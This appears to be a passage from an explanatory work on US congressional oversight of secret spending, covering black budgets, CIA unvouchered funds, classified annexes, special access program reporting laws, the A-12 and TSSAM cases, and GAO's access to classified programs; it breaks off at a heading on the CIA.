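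Withholding notice for a few hours before a raid is the easiest delay to defend, because troops' lives depend on surprise. The need for secrecy does not justify briefing only one party unless officials can show that the excluded members are more likely to leak. The law on covert action names leaders of both parties, so a president cannot lawfully limit a Gang of Eight notice to allies. Where notice is only a custom, the president can leave out the members with the most political reason to ask difficult questions.

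## How does Congress fund secret programs, and can it follow the money?

A president can leave members of Congress out of a briefing, but a secret program still needs money. Under the Constitution, officials can draw money from the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it by law. The same sentence requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of its receipts and spending. This requirement, known as the Statement and Account Clause, seems to conflict with a black budget, which is spending whose purpose or amount is classified. But the clause does not specify how detailed the account must be, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether secret spending violates it.

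### The taxpayer who asked for the CIA's accounts

In 1967 a taxpayer named William Richardson wrote to the Government Printing Office for the accounts the clause requires. The Treasury sent him its regular reports on federal receipts and spending, which did not show what the CIA spent. When he asked for more, the Treasury said it had no other information. Richardson sued, complaining that the government had asked him to accept "a fraudulent document."

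An appeals court allowed the case to go ahead, partly because Richardson could hardly challenge an appropriation he knew nothing about. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4 in *United States v. Richardson* (1974). It held that he lacked standing, the personal stake needed to bring a federal lawsuit, because the secrecy affected him no more than anyone else.

Richardson had argued that he could not vote intelligently without knowing how the CIA spent its money. Chief Justice Warren Burger acknowledged in the majority opinion that perhaps nobody could ever bring such a case, which suggested to him that the Constitution had left the matter to Congress and, ultimately, to the voters. This answer is unsatisfying because Richardson's complaint was that voters lacked the information.

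The majority did not rule on the secret accounts themselves, but wrote in a footnote that Congress has "plenary power" to decide what agencies must report, and that the historical evidence, though inconclusive, suggests the clause was meant to permit some secrecy. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted against Richardson, wrote that the clause could be viewed as "the most democratic of limitations" on spending. The decision left enforcement of the clause to Congress, which had already exempted the CIA from ordinary accounting.

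### Money without receipts

A federal official who spends money normally needs a voucher, a record of who was paid and for what. For unvouchered funds, an official's signed certificate is enough. As early as 1793, a law let President George Washington certify the amount of any diplomatic spending whose details he thought it unwise to disclose.

The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 gave the CIA's director a similar power, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The agency may spend money without regard to the usual laws on government expenditure. For purposes "of a confidential, extraordinary, or emergency nature," the director's certificate counts as a "sufficient voucher." The Supreme Court noted in Richardson's case that Congress had also made special accounting rules for the FBI, foreign affairs and the Atomic Energy Commission.

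The CIA has a good reason to want its director to be able to certify spending without receipts. A foreign official who sells secrets will not sign a receipt, and a paper trail could get that person killed. But the director also runs the agency that spent the money, and no one can tell from the certificate alone whether the money was stolen.

In 2022 Congress required the CIA director to notify the intelligence committees and the defense subcommittees of the Appropriations Committees within 30 days of making a "novel and significant expenditure" under the agency's general spending power. Congress did not define the phrase, so the agency could decide what to report. According to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Title 50, §3510*, a change in December 2025 gave the director 180 days to write rules defining it and required a briefing for the same committees. The CIA still writes the definition, but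 the committees can now object to it before a dispute over specific spending arises.

### Following a secret dollar

Suppose the CIA wants money for a new listening device. Its request goes into the National Intelligence Program, which funds all of the CIA and other intelligence work that serves more than one department. The Director of National Intelligence manages this budget, while a Pentagon under secretary manages the separate Military Intelligence Program, which funds intelligence that supports military operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that officials justify each national program to the intelligence committees in classified budget books. The leaders whom Stimson briefed in 1944 received no comparable budget documents.

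The intelligence committees then write a bill to authorize the spending. The public text contains almost no amounts. It refers instead to a Schedule of Authorizations in the classified annex, a secret document that accompanies the bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) explains that the schedule "has the legal status of public law," although the public may not read it. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* uses the same language.

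Authorization matters more for intelligence than for most programs. Under the U.S. Code's *Funding of intelligence activities*, an agency may generally spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if Congress specifically authorized it for that use. One exception is the contingency reserve that the CIA draws on for covert actions. This rule would give the intelligence committees strong control over the agencies, but appropriators can also satisfy it. Annual defense spending laws usually include a sentence deeming their intelligence money authorized until an intelligence authorization act passes. No such act became law between December 2004 and October 2010, and the agencies kept operating.

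The money comes mostly from the defense appropriations bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes the bill for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, as funding both the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the total at $1.07 trillion. Congress places most intelligence money inside ordinary military accounts, originally for security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024). The Air Force uses the term "pass-through" funding for the large sums in its budget that other organizations spend.

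A few intelligence accounts are public. OpenOMB's *Intelligence Community Management Account*, a page on a website that tracks how the White House budget office releases money, lists one at $629.1 million for fiscal 2026, less than one percent of that year's national intelligence request.

The CIA still has to get its money out of the military account, and the 1949 act provides for this too. The U.S. Code's *General authorities* reproduces the relevant section, which lets any agency transfer money to the CIA with the White House budget office's approval, despite the laws that restrict transfers between appropriations. The CIA may then spend the money free of the limits on the original account. A member of Congress needs the classified documents to trace the money, because the heading under which Congress approved it in the public bill need not describe what it buys.

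Officials can also move money after Congress has voted, either by transferring it between accounts or by "reprogramming" it for a different purpose within the same account. The National Security Act allows national intelligence money to be moved only with the budget office's approval and for a higher-priority use. The Director of National Intelligence also needs the consent of a department's head to take $150 million or more, or 5 percent or more, of the department's intelligence money in a year. These two limits mainly protect departments from the director. Congress relies on being notified of the changes, and on a separate rule that bars agencies from funding an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied money.

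### Who reads the annex?

The Senate Intelligence Committee sends its annex to the president and to the Appropriations Committees of both houses. Any senator may read it, subject to the committee's rules. House members can ask to read the House Intelligence Committee's annex in that committee's secure offices.

Few members of Congress read the classified annex to the intelligence bill. The Boston Globe reported in 2006 that nearly all House members had chosen not to read that year's classified bill before voting on it. The document is technical, and members cannot take it away or bring an aide who lacks the right clearances. Members who have studied it must also be careful never to repeat anything from it, so they can speak less freely than colleagues who have read only newspapers.

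Members often vote on long public bills without reading them either, but outsiders read those bills and can point out problems. For the annex, members can rely only on what colleagues on the committees tell them. A member who finds a doubtful item can hardly campaign for an amendment when they can't name the program or its cost. Most of the scrutiny therefore falls to the intelligence committees, the defense appropriators and their staffs.

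### What the published totals show

Until 2007 even the total budget for national intelligence was normally secret. A law passed that year, on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission, requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish the amount Congress appropriated within 30 days after each fiscal year ends. The president may waive or postpone publication if it would damage national security. A 2010 law requires the president to publish the amount requested as well. No statute requires publication of the military intelligence total, which the Pentagon has released voluntarily since 2010.

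Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for national intelligence in fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), a statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. With $27.8 billion for military intelligence, the two programs received $101.1 billion. For fiscal 2026 the military total rose to $30.9 billion, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) reports. (The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

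The requests for fiscal 2027 show how little the public can learn from a budget total. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives $81.9 billion, the same as the previous year's request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives $50.0 billion, about 50 percent more than the previous year's request of $33.6 billion. The department's only explanation was that the figure was "aligned to strategic priorities of the Secretary of War." The public cannot tell whether the increase would buy satellites or software, or whether officials moved existing programs into this budget from another one.

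The totals also leave out some intelligence work. Departments pay for some of their own intelligence gathering separately, and the military program excludes weapons that collect intelligence only as a secondary function, such as the Reaper drone.

The public has seen a detailed breakdown of the intelligence budget only once. In August 2013 the Washington Post published parts of the classified budget summary for fiscal 2013, which Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The government had already released the total request of $52.6 billion. The summary showed that this included about $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates spy satellites. The CIA's share surprised outside experts, who had thought the agencies with expensive satellites and eavesdropping equipment had larger budgets.

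ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget* shows that Congress appropriated $52.7 billion that year and that automatic spending cuts reduced it to $49.0 billion. The public could see the size of the cut but not which agencies had lost the money. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2014, 2015, 2018 and 2019 that would have required the president to publish the amount requested for each agency, but none became law.

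### The satellite agency's lost money

Committees with full access can lose track of money too. In August 1994 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee announced that the NRO was building a headquarters near Dulles Airport in Virginia for more than $300 million, and that the agency had never properly told them the full cost. The government had admitted only two years earlier that the NRO existed. The buildings were in plain view, but the public had thought they were a private company's offices.

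The committees had approved the money without recognizing the project. The NRO had spread the cost through its budget instead of listing it as a single construction project, though its officials maintained that they had given Congress the information. A review by the Defense Department and the CIA found no intent to mislead but faulted the NRO for not following the intelligence agencies' budget guidelines. This account is plausible, but it is worrying because it means that ordinary bad bookkeeping was enough to hide a large office complex from the committees funding it.

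A year later, newspapers reported that the NRO had also built up more than $1 billion in unspent money. Later counts raised the total to nearly $4 billion. Some balance was normal, because satellites take years to build and Congress provides money that can be used over several years. But each of the NRO's secret programs had kept its own reserves, and the agency's managers had no reliable total. In February 1996 CIA director John Deutch and Defense Secretary William Perry removed the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy, Jimmie Hill.

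The unspent money was a more serious problem for oversight than the building. An agency with a large reserve can start or enlarge a program without asking for new money, as the War Department did in the first year of the atomic bomb project. The committees had the legal right to every figure they needed, but the NRO had not added the figures up, and GAO, which might have done so for Congress, has had limited access to intelligence agencies.

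### Financial statements that may be altered

Federal agencies publish yearly financial statements, which are separate from the budget and report what they own, owe and have spent. In October 2018 the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, which writes the rules for these statements, issued a standard on classified activities that lets an agency change its public statements to hide secrets. For example, the agency may move an amount from one line to another, or report one organization's finances as part of another's. These changes must not alter the agency's bottom line, but the board can permit other changes through interpretations that may themselves be classified.

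Agencies must disclose that the rules allow such changes, whether or not they have made any, so readers can't tell which agencies' figures have been altered. During the board's consultation, the accounting firm Kearney & Company objected that the proposal was a major departure from existing federal accounting. Supporters could answer that accurate statements might expose a secret program, and that agencies needed a lawful alternative to publishing them. That need was becoming more pressing because the Defense Department was undergoing its first full audit that year.

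The standard does not affect the classified budget books, so the intelligence committees lose little. It mainly hurts people who depend on the public accounts, including most members of Congress. Richardson's complaint about a fraudulent document was an exaggeration in 1967, when he objected to missing details, but it would be more accurate today.

### How much secrecy does the budget need?

George Tenet, who ran the CIA from 1997 to 2004, made the main security argument in a court declaration that the Congressional Research Service quotes. He wrote that foreign governments could compare one year's budget with the next, learn whether Congress thought American intelligence was adequate, and then redirect their efforts to frustrate it.

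This is a weak case for hiding the overall total. A single figure for 18 organizations combines satellites, salaries and office rent, and an enemy can do little with the knowledge that it rose by 4 percent. Tenet himself had published the totals for 1997 and 1998, which differed by only $0.1 billion. The government has released the figure every year since 2007, and the Pentagon says publishing its own total "does not jeopardize any classified activities."

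The argument for secrecy gets stronger as the figures get narrower. If a country saw a sudden increase for a small program to break its codes, it could change them. Agency totals fall between the overall figure and the figures for single programs. The 2013 leak exposed some agency totals, but the Post published program details at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the totals alone did any damage. The 9/11 Commission recommended releasing the agency totals as well as the overall figure, and called for a separate appropriations act for intelligence. The Congressional Research Service mistakenly describes the commission as wanting only the overall figure released.

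A separate intelligence appropriations act would help Congress see what it was voting for and end the need to pass the CIA's money through military accounts. It would also take control of that money away from the defense subcommittees, which have little reason to give it up. Tenet's concern about what foreign governments could learn from the figures is a weak argument against a separate act, because Congress could still keep the individual programs in a classified annex.

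## What does Congress learn about special access programs?

Most secret weapons work falls outside the intelligence laws. The Pentagon protects the most sensitive of this work in special access programs (SAPs), which restrict access more tightly than the normal classification rules. A SAP can cover a whole bomber, the guidance system of an otherwise unclassified aircraft, or a military operation. Since 1987 a law has required the Pentagon to report to Congress on these programs, but the requirement for the main annual reports lapsed at the end of 2021.

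### How a program becomes a SAP

Under the executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009, only six senior officials and their principal deputies can normally create a special access program (SAP). The six include the secretaries of defense and energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Before creating a SAP, an official must decide that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary security would not protect it. Under a 2015 Department of Defense manual, officials should keep a SAP only "when absolutely necessary" or when a statute requires it.

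*Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989), a Congressional Research Service brief, describes how the Pentagon managed special access programs (SAPs) at the time. A military service had to explain in writing why normal security was inadequate for a program, and arrange for people with access to handle its contracts, inspections and audits. Most SAPs ended automatically after five years unless officials renewed them. Nobody could get access by rank or title alone, which was also Groves's rule on the Manhattan Project. The Pentagon has since rewritten its procedures several times, most recently in *Special Access Program Policy* (Department of Defense, 2024).

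A special access program may contain compartments, sub-compartments and projects, each with its own access list (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). A single entry in a report to Congress can therefore cover several separate pieces of work.

SAPs also differ in how much officials may admit about them. The government admits that an acknowledged SAP exists but keeps its details secret, as it did with the B-2 stealth bomber in the late 1980s. The existence of an unacknowledged SAP is classified. The F-117 stealth fighter was unacknowledged until November 1988, although the press had written about it for years. Both kinds go through the normal reporting process, but waived SAPs are exempt from it, and the Pentagon tells only a few leaders of the defense committees about them. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of these leaders at eight, but they are not the Gang of Eight,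 who hear about covert action.

### The history behind the 1987 law

In the early 1980s the Pentagon shared information on SAPs under informal arrangements with the armed services committees and the defense appropriators. The House Armed Services Committee calculated that secret spending grew eightfold between 1981 and 1986, and its chairman, Les Aspin, said that two weapons, the B-2 and the Advanced Cruise Missile, accounted for a major part of the money. Press reports put the total at $5.5 billion in fiscal 1981 and at $24 billion to $35 billion in the fiscal 1990 request. Maroni warns that these figures included some intelligence programs.

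Members suspected that the military was using special access to avoid purchasing rules or hide mismanagement. A Pentagon commission had considered this possibility in 1985 but documented no real evidence of it. In 1987, the Defense Investigative Service, which inspected security at defense contractors, provided stronger evidence of poor control. It reviewed 101 SAPs at 607 contractor sites. According to the House committee, it found a "significant number" of programs that were illegitimate or unknown to the people supposed to police them. Inspectors had never visited a quarter of the contractors' SAP operations and had visited another quarter only once.

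A Pentagon official called the finding about illegitimate and unknown programs "completely wrong." But the secretary of defense convened a panel to review the study and approved 40 of its 42 recommendations.

The Pentagon opposed new legislation, arguing that an enemy could learn from even a budget figure which technologies the United States was pursuing and whether it had made a breakthrough. Maroni thought this might be true of programs whose existence the Pentagon denied, but less so of a bomber that everyone knew about. Aspin and the committee's senior Republican, William Dickinson, had argued in 1986 that the government could declassify 70 percent of SAP funding without harming security.

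Congress put reporting rules in the defense authorization act of December 4, 1987. Representative Barbara Boxer proposed the notices of new programs, and Senator Lowell Weicker proposed the annual reports on costs and milestones. The act also required regular cost reports on three weapons, including a Navy aircraft that later became the A-12. A year later the Air Force published its first cost estimate for the B-2, $516 million per aircraft.

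### What the Pentagon must report

The rules are now in section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. As written, they require a report by March 1 each year giving the total budget request for SAPs. For each program, the report must briefly describe the work and its major milestones. The report must also give the program's actual cost in every past year, its estimated total cost, and cost estimates for the current year, the coming year and the four years after that.

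A second annual report, due by February 1, covers new SAPs. The secretary of defense must justify each one, estimate its total cost and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission. This could help a committee notice that two services are secretly paying for the same thing.

The original law let the Pentagon start a SAP first and report it later. In 1990 Congress added a rule, effective in October 1991, that no SAP may begin until the defense committees have received notice and 30 days have passed. As with the waiting periods for atomic energy, the committees get time to object but no vote. The Pentagon had also been required to report a change in a program's status within 30 days afterward. Congress instead required it to report a planned change in a program's classification at least 14 days in advance.

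All these figures come from the programs themselves. Section 119 does not require an independent cost estimate or an explanation of a missed milestone.

### The waiver

The secretary of defense may leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security. The secretary must decide case by case, and must give the omitted information and the reason for omitting it to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. This group is usually counted as eight people, two from each of the armed services committees and defense appropriations subcommittees. The statute also lists the full Appropriations Committees, which could raise the number to twelve.

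The waiver covers the contents of reports and does not mention the 30-day rule, so on a plain reading the defense committees must receive notice of every new SAP, including one the secretary intends to waive. But the law does not specify how much a notice must contain, or whether telling a committee's chair counts as telling the committee. Hoekstra and his critics disagreed about this in the case of the NSA's surveillance.

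Leaders who learn of a waived SAP have somewhat more staff help than the Gang of Eight usually gets. A U.S. Air Force (2017) policy allows the staff directors of the defense and intelligence committees to have access too, within their committees' areas of responsibility. Any other aide or member needs approval from the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary. But a staff director is usually a capable generalist, who may need an engineer's help to judge whether a secret aircraft will fly.

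### The annual reports that expired

The requirements for both annual reports ended on December 31, 2021, according to a note printed after section 119. The section's text still includes them, even in a copy of the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* checked for updates in August 2026. They ended because a 2016 law set a final date for dozens of Pentagon reports. The law's list, which the U.S. Code reproduces under a different section, includes "Section 119(a) and (b)," the two annual reports. Congress later exempted several reports from the cutoff, but not those in section 119.

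Section 119 therefore no longer requires the Pentagon to send Congress either annual report. The Pentagon must still notify Congress at least 30 days before starting a SAP, and report changes in a program's classification or in the Pentagon's criteria for creating SAPs.

Congress seems to have ended the reports as part of a general effort to reduce paperwork. The Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018) describes years of complaints about the number of reports Congress demanded from the Pentagon. The panel wanted every such requirement to expire after five years unless members chose to renew it. Automatic expiry is a sensible way to eliminate reports nobody reads, but it works poorly for secret programs. Outsiders who use a public report can complain if it disappears, but few people outside the defense committees ever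 saw the SAP reports.

The committees still receive classified budget material each year, and can refuse money to a program whose officials will not explain its costs. But they now have to ask or bargain for a history of costs and milestones that the law once guaranteed them.

Four days before the reports expired, Congress barred the secretary of defense and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within the committees' jurisdiction, including SAPs. The ban is in the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*. Read literally, it conflicts with the practice of showing waived SAPs only to committee leaders. The Pentagon could respond that Congress left the waiver in place and that a specific rule should prevail over a general one. Either way, the right of access is most useful when a committee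 already knows that a program exists.

### Programs under other laws

Section 119 applies only to Defense Department programs that officials have formally designated as SAPs. Congress has passed other laws to cover some of the gaps.

| Law | Programs covered | Who receives notice | Wait before starting | Can officials withhold details from reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 119 | Defense Department SAPs | Defense committees | 30 days | Yes, but committee leaders receive them |
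| 10 U.S.C. 119a | Defense Department programs with lighter special controls | Defense committees | 30 days, except in an emergency | Yes, but committee leaders receive them |
| 50 U.S.C. 2426 | Nuclear security SAPs | Defense committees | 30 days, unless waived | Yes, but committee leaders receive them |
| 50 U.S.C. 3348 | SAPs in most other departments | Party leaders and the committees responsible | 30 days | Yes, but the same leaders and committees receive them |
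| 50 U.S.C. 3348a | Programs in bodies the other laws miss | Four party leaders | 30 days, and no spending before a briefing | No |

The military can protect a program with "alternative compensatory control measures," such as a code name and a list of people allowed to know about it, without calling it a SAP. In 2016 Congress closed this loophole with Section 119a, which applies nearly the same reporting rules to these programs as to SAPs. A program can start before the committees are notified if waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage," but they must be told within 10 days. The U.S. Code has no expiry note for the annual reports on these programs, so Congress appears to have a firmer legal right to yearly figures on them than on full SAPs.

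The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has the most permissive rule. Under *Congressional oversight of special access programs* in the U.S. Code, its head can waive both the 30-day wait and the contents of reports. Other departments follow a stricter rule, section 3348 of title 50. A department head can leave sensitive details out of a report, but the same committees must still receive those details, including the committees responsible for the department, the Senate's homeland security committee and the House's main oversight committee.

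Intelligence agencies call their equivalents controlled access programs. Some of these are unacknowledged too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community*. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires periodic briefings on them and restricts how agencies set them up.

The newest of these laws, section 3348a, dates from March 15, 2022. It applies to "any element or portion of the Federal Government" outside the Defense Department, the nuclear agency, the intelligence agencies and the departments under section 3348, so it could cover an office in the White House. The U.S. Code defines the programs to include any "similar sensitive program," even one the president ordered. Officials must notify the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker and the House minority leader, then wait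 30 days. They may not spend money on the program until the head of the body running it has briefed those four.

This spending ban is the strongest of these rules, and the law provides no waiver. It might have covered the NSC staff's secret work for the contras. But the four leaders, like the seven legislators who knew about the atomic bomb, don't have to sit on a committee with the expertise to examine what they are told.

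The law also leaves a gap because it exempts whole organizations, not just the programs they already report. If the Pentagon invented a new label for a restricted program, section 3348a would not apply, and officials could argue that sections 119 and 119a did not either.

### The A-12

The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft the Navy wanted for its carriers. Congress had more information about it than about most SAPs. The 1987 act already required cost reports. By 1989 the Pentagon had also agreed to show its data on the aircraft to any member who asked, and GAO was reviewing the program.

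In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12 aircraft. The contract capped the government's payments at about $4.8 billion and made the companies responsible for anything above that. On April 26, 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney presented a review of major aircraft programs to Congress and supported continuing the A-12, though he planned to buy fewer. On June 1 the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that costs would exceed the cap and that they could not absorb the loss.

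Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, reported in November after an investigation that there had been warning signs for months. The program's manager had relied on the optimistic end of his staff's cost estimates. A Pentagon cost analyst had predicted a large overrun before Cheney went to Congress, but Cheney had not received the warning. He canceled the A-12 on January 7, 1991, saying that nobody could tell him how much more money it would need. The government had paid the companies more than $2 billion and received no aircraft.

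Beach blamed an "abiding cultural problem" in which officials were reluctant to pass on bad news. Public programs suffer from that too, so secrecy was probably not the main cause. But secrecy made the problem easier to hide, because few people could compare the manager's claims with the companies' figures, and reporters and outside engineers could not follow the schedule closely enough to notice it slipping.

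Secrecy may also have made the aircraft harder to build. The two companies later argued in court that the government had withheld lessons about stealth that it had learned in other secret programs. The courts never settled whether this was true, because the evidence was secret. Critics of SAPs had already complained in the 1980s that access limits stopped people in one program from learning from another, and the Pentagon had conceded that extra security might have this effect.

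In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system was "now adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support." In 2013 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that such complaints had become less common, partly because the Pentagon ran these programs in a more standard way, but that outsiders could not tell whether the programs were more successful.

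The A-12 program shows the risk of relying on reports alone. Cheney could not have given Congress an accurate account in April, because his department had not given him one. The annual reports under section 119 would have contained the same optimistic figures.

### Could Congress detect an unreported program?

Congress knew about the A-12, but in July 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told a House subcommittee under oath that officials had hidden other programs from Congress. He said the government had for decades recovered crashed craft of "non-human" origin and tried to copy their technology, and that officials had denied him access to this work and paid for it with money meant for other purposes. Grusch had not seen any such craft and relied on interviews with more than 40 people. He said he had given names and details to an inspector general.

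The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office investigates unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's current term for UFOs. In a historical review published in March 2024, the office found no evidence that the government or any company had ever possessed extraterrestrial technology. It concluded that some of the programs witnesses described did not exist and that others were real secret programs unrelated to alien craft. It traced much of the story to a small group of people repeating one another's claims.

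The office did find that people who believed the government already had alien craft had persuaded officials at the Department of Homeland Security to consider a SAP, code-named Kona Blue, to study the craft. The department's leaders rejected it. In 2021 officials had also expanded an intelligence program to cover such work, without good reason, and later shut it down. Neither effort had obtained any craft.

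Witnesses could be sincere but wrong. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that some Air Force commanders had hazed new officers for decades with fake briefings about a secret program to study alien technology. Some of those officers never learned it was a joke. The Pentagon's investigators knew about the practice but left it out of their 2024 review, which gave skeptics of their office a fair reason to complain.

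Congress has responded with rules that apply whichever side is right. A law of December 2022 lets people describe secret programs to the Pentagon office even if they have signed a secrecy agreement. If a witness reveals a program that officials never clearly reported to Congress, the committees must be told within 72 hours. In December 2023 Congress barred spending on work involving these phenomena under special access controls unless the Director of National Intelligence had given the details to the relevant committees and congressional leaders. It also restricted contractors from billing the government for their own related research without telling Congress. Members dropped a Senate proposal for an independent board to review the government's records.

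The spending limits would be hard to enforce against people already hiding a program. They are useful mostly because they make it clear to an accountant or lawyer who discovers such a program that the payments are illegal.

The evidence strongly favors the Pentagon office over Grusch on whether alien craft exist. Nobody has publicly produced a craft, an authenticated program document or a budget record that supports his account. His narrower claim, that some secret work has escaped proper reporting, is much easier to believe because inspectors reported the same problem in 1987. But the office is part of the department it was investigating, so Congress cannot treat its denial as conclusive.

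Committees could check a witness's claims themselves. If the witness names a program, a contractor and a building, cleared staff can compare those names with the notices Congress has received. This requires someone who can see all the notices. In 1989 the Pentagon maintained that Congress as a whole knew about every SAP, but Maroni found that no single committee aide had access to all the information. Today that person would also need access to information about waived programs and the programs of the intelligence agencies, which report to different committees.

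Staff could also work backward from contractors, as the Defense Investigative Service did. Even a hidden program needs secure rooms, cleared employees and payments. Staff could match these against reported programs and ask about any that belonged to none of them. A search that found nothing would be much better evidence that no hidden program existed than another denial from the Pentagon, though it would not be proof.

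## Can Congress's auditors examine classified programs?

Matching a contractor's secure rooms and payments against the programs Congress knows about would take months and require people who understand accounting, contracts and engineering. Congress employs such people at GAO, which has about 3,000 staff. Even the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had only about 20. A GAO team with the right clearances can spend two years on a single subject, which no member of Congress can do. GAO does most of its work at the request of committee chairs and ranking minority members, so a ranking member who cannot issue a subpoena alone can still ask for an audit.

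The Pentagon has let these auditors into many of its most secret programs, but the CIA has mostly kept them out.

### The right to see records

Federal law requires every agency, including the CIA, to give GAO information about its "duties, powers, activities, organization, and financial transactions." GAO must keep the information as confidential as the agency does. If the agency does not provide the records within a reasonable time, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can send the agency's head a written demand. The agency head has 20 days to respond, after which GAO can sue.

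Hinton (2001), in *Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities*, explained the exceptions to Congress on GAO's behalf. GAO has no right to audit the CIA's unvouchered spending, for which the director's certificate replaces receipts. For three other kinds of records GAO keeps its right of access but cannot go to court to enforce it:

- records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence
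- records that another law specifically exempts
- internal deliberations and law enforcement records, if the president or the White House budget director certifies that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations

GAO is in a stronger legal position when it asks the Air Force for records on a secret bomber than when it asks the CIA for records, because a bomber is not a foreign intelligence activity.

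GAO's one major attempt to use its power to sue failed, in a case unrelated to military secrets. In 2001 it asked Vice President Dick Cheney for the names of people who had met the energy policy group he led. Cheney refused, and the comptroller general, David Walker, sued him in February 2002. The White House could have blocked the suit by issuing a certificate but did not. A federal judge dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* (2002) that December because Walker had no personal stake in the records, and neither house nor any committee had authorized him to sue or issued its own subpoena. GAO did not appeal.

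Congress responded in January 2017 with a law stating that the comptroller general may sue for records and that courts must recognize this authorization. The law deals with one of the judge's objections, but a court might still hold that Congress cannot give its auditor a personal stake by passing a law. It is therefore unclear whether an agency that refuses to give GAO records today would lose in court.

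### Inside the Pentagon's secret programs

GAO began examining special access programs in the 1980s. In May 1988 it reported that the Pentagon had no clear definition of a special access program, no complete list of them and no central office that knew about them all. GAO could not determine how many existed. Officials often justified special access by citing a program's sensitivity, without showing that normal security was inadequate.

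In a follow-up a year later, GAO found improvement, with more organizations reviewing the programs. But some of these reviewers had trouble getting timely access themselves, and the Air Force and Navy had not fully complied with the Pentagon's reporting rules. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) compared the costs, delays and performance of secret weapons programs with those of ordinary ones. Few people outside the Pentagon could have attempted this comparison, because it required access to many secret programs.

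GAO also audited individual weapons. The Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile was a stealthy cruise missile that the Pentagon began developing in secret in 1986, and its range was still classified in 1994. GAO's *Missile Development* (1993) found that the missile had not yet been shown to work under operational conditions. Problems with major subsystems had delayed flight tests, and the cost per missile was rising. GAO recommended that the Pentagon demonstrate the most difficult parts of the missile's performance, with all the necessary software, before approving production.

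The Air Force had better news in August 1994. Fulghum's *Stealthy TSSAM Aces Tests but Faces Budget Battle* reports that two test missiles hit the center of targets nine feet wide or less. But in December the secretary of defense canceled the $13.7 billion program. GAO's *Missile Development* (1995) attributes the cancellation to development difficulties and the rising cost of each missile, both of which GAO had reported fourteen months earlier. The Pentagon had not acted on GAO's recommendation before the cancellation, and a series of failed flight tests might have ended the program anyway. Still, the audit gave Congress an account of the missile's problems from people who were not trying to sell it.

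An audit in progress guarantees nothing. GAO had begun reviewing the A-12 aircraft before Cheney gave Congress his mistaken account of it.

The Pentagon decides which auditors may see a special access program. A 2010 directive, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs*, let Government Accountability Office (GAO) staff see these programs if they had the right clearance and the Pentagon's special access office agreed. The office first had to consult the chair and ranking minority member of a defense or intelligence committee.

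GAO's recent experience with the Pentagon has been good except where the secrets are most sensitive. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) counted 741 GAO reviews of the department between October 2021 and August 2024. GAO reported significant delays in only five. The inspector general examined three of these and found that officials took 10 to 23 months to hand over everything the auditors needed.

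The longest delay was in a GAO review of nuclear forces. Officials took 4 months to give GAO the government's 2022 nuclear policy review and 18 months to provide its guidance on using nuclear weapons. For 5 of those months, officials passed the request around the Pentagon's policy office, sometimes because they wanted it in a different format. GAO issued its classified report in October 2024, more than two and a half years after it announced the review.

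The DoD Inspector General found confusion rather than a plan to obstruct. In another review, the official responsible for helping GAO took five months to start the internal request, and had received no guidance on how to do the job. The policy office then took six months to make a decision that the Pentagon's own rules required within 21 days. GAO never sent the formal demand that would have triggered the 20-day deadline. It probably wanted to protect a relationship that worked well in the other 736 reviews, but its restraint meant that officials faced no consequences for the delays.

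GAO's *Restricted Reports* lists the titles of classified and controlled reports issued since September 2014. Members of Congress can ask for copies, and a member who sits on no defense committee can at least find out that a report exists. The title of the nuclear report includes its main recommendation, that the Pentagon should quickly set a time frame for deciding how to respond to growing threats.

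### Shut out of the CIA

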